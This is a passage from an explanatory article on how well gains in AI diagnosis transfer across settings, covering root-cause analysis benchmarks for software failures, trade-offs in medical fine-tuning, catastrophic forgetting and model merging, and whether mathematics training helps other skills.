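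A change in telemetry can make a diagnosis method less accurate even on the same application. BARO ranked the right service first in 84.8% of Sock Shop faults in one release of a benchmark and in 6.7% in the next. The later release also recorded disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases. The right service was still among its top three suggestions 95.6% of the time.

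Language models can trade places too. In OpenRCA's original agent, Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 overall but not at the telecom company.

The audit also casts some doubt on MetaRCA's advantage. Hu and colleagues included a simple threshold detector, written for OpenRCA, that picks the component with the largest relative change. On the later release of the three demonstration applications, it ranked the right service first in 73%, 94% and 79% of faults. MetaRCA scored 66%, 79% and 75% on nearly the same faults. The teams evidently ran their tests differently, since CIRCA scored 67% on Online Boutique in one study and 27% in the other. Still, the results on these applications don't show that diagnosis needs causal knowledge. The China Unicom failures are better evidence that it does, but Liang and colleagues did not test such a detector on them. The detector also doesn't work everywhere, since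 it never exceeded 12.5% on PetShop, another demonstration system.

### From exams to consultations

Clinical tasks can differ as much as computer systems do. Jeong and colleagues found that training that improved exam results did not consistently help with clinical notes. Improving one medical skill can even weaken another. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean internet company NAVER, cites an earlier model that was rewarded during training for good answers in health conversations. The model's score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its accuracy on the specialist exam MedXpertQA fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. NAVER's team saw a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on consultations, even when they mixed in exam questions.

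An exam question has one correct answer, but a good reply to a worried patient may begin by asking for missing information, so the team trained separate specialists for open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis and consultations. A single student model then wrote its own answers, and the specialist for each task supplied its learned word preferences as feedback. The student scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard without extended reasoning, compared with 23.0 for the original Gemma, and its exam scores held steady or rose slightly.

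Medical training needed four teachers, which suggests that it did not mainly improve one general ability to reason. However, a model can lose exam marks by adopting the wrong style of answer, so the trade-off doesn't prove that reasoning got worse.

### General skills after medical training

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on about 534,000 medical examples, then tested them on a broad set of academic questions (MMLU-Pro), school science (ARC-Challenge) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The last row of the table compares Google's MedGemma with the Gemma 3 model it is based on. All figures are changes in percentage points.

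| Model | Medical exam questions | General average | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +5.3 | −10.9 | −20.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | +4.9 | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.2 | +3.2 | −5.5 |
| Apertus-8B | +3.3 | −13.4 | −31.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.2 | −5.9 | −17.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.6 | −6.5 | −20.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | +7.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

Most of the damage was to instruction following rather than question answering. Using a different model to write the training answers recovered about a third of the loss for the two Apertus models, so part of the damage came from the original model's style. MedGemma gained the most on medical questions and lost little elsewhere, so improving medical skill doesn't cause a fixed loss of general ability.

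The apparent general gains are no more reliable. EuroLLM-22B's 16.2-point rise on MMLU-Pro is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the scoring program marked answers it couldn't read as wrong, and the share of such answers fell from 40.7% before training to 2.0% afterwards. Among readable answers, accuracy fell from about 54% to 49%, although the questions with readable answers before training may have been easier.

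Developers can limit how much general ability a model loses in fine-tuning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary medical fine-tuning lowered the average general score from 86.1 to 81.3, while a modified method kept it at 84.5 with slightly better medical scores. Developers can also merge the fine-tuned model's weights with those of a general model. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) found that merging preserved both clinical skill and the ability to follow instructions.

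Doll and colleagues tested how merging affects general skills. Continued pretraining on German medical text lowered seven of their eight Qwen models' scores on mathematics problems in German. After merging, all eight matched or exceeded their original average on general tests, and six did better at mathematics than before. One model with 1.7 billion weights scored 34.7% in mathematics originally, 32.3% after medical training and 47.5% after merging. Since medical training alone had not improved its score, the gain must depend on the merging, perhaps because the merged model completes its answers more reliably.

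NAVER's recipe provides the most favourable result for medical training. It improved Qwen3.8-27B's scores on all six general tests, though the specialists learned only from medical data, so the training may have taught Qwen something useful outside medicine. The same recipe produced only small, mixed changes in Gemma 4.

### Mathematical training and other subjects

The opposite test is to train a model on a subject that demands reasoning and see whether it gets better at medicine. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They taught one copy to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions (SFT) and rewarded another for correct final answers to the same problems (RL).

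| Test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved every score in the table, while fine-tuning raised some and lowered others. This is probably because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text it would not have written, whereas RL strengthens the better of its own answers. Huan and colleagues found that the RL model's choice of words stayed much closer to the original model's. They also compared more than 20 existing models and found that RL-trained ones consistently transferred better. Those models differ in many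 other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

The size of the transfer is harder to judge. The researchers measure it with a Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

If mathematics scores rise by 50% and other scores by 10%, the index is 20. Relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting point, and the planning score began at 10.7%. The RL model's index for other reasoning tests is about 80, but would be about 15 without the planning test. Another fine-tuned model had an index of 741.5, mainly because its planning score rose and the index divides by its mathematics gain, which was small. That model got worse at programming and healthcare exams. The paper also reports an average of 60.0% for the RL model on the four other reasoning tests, but its scores average 51.0%.

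The RL model gained only 2.6 points in healthcare, compared with 42.7 in competition mathematics. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the starting score looks too low. Llama 2 7B, a much older and smaller model, scored 40.4% on HeadQA in M-QALM. Differences in prompting or in how the researchers read the answers may explain the low starting score. They could also hide a larger gain or make a small one appear where there was none.

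The most direct test of transfer between medicine and IT operations would be to train a model on patient cases and measure its accuracy on computer failures, then do the reverse. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested models on computer failures. Both kinds of diagnosis involve weighing competing causes, so training on one could plausibly help with the other, but these results don't show how large the benefit would be.

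### Engineering that leaves the model unchanged

Retrieval, input preparation and written rules can't pass this kind of test because they don't change the model's weights. If fault-free profiles help a model diagnose one bank's failures more accurately, the model without them is no better at medicine, or even at another bank's failures. The engineering is no less valuable for that, and it can't cause forgetting. A hospital can also switch off an unhelpful search system much more easily than it can undo training.

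The procedure can transfer even though the model has learned nothing. For example, Lee and colleagues rebuilt their fault-free profiles for the four datasets on which they tried the bank-trained adapter. Similarly, a hospital can keep its search program and replace the textbooks it searches with its own protocols.

How easily this kind of engineering transfers depends on how much work each new system requires. A fault-free profile requires enough recent data and the times of past incidents. MetaRCA requires a map of the system's components and their types, and Liang and colleagues caution that they tested it only on systems built from similar technology. Mined rules require failures that someone has already diagnosed, so they are the hardest of the three to produce for a new system.
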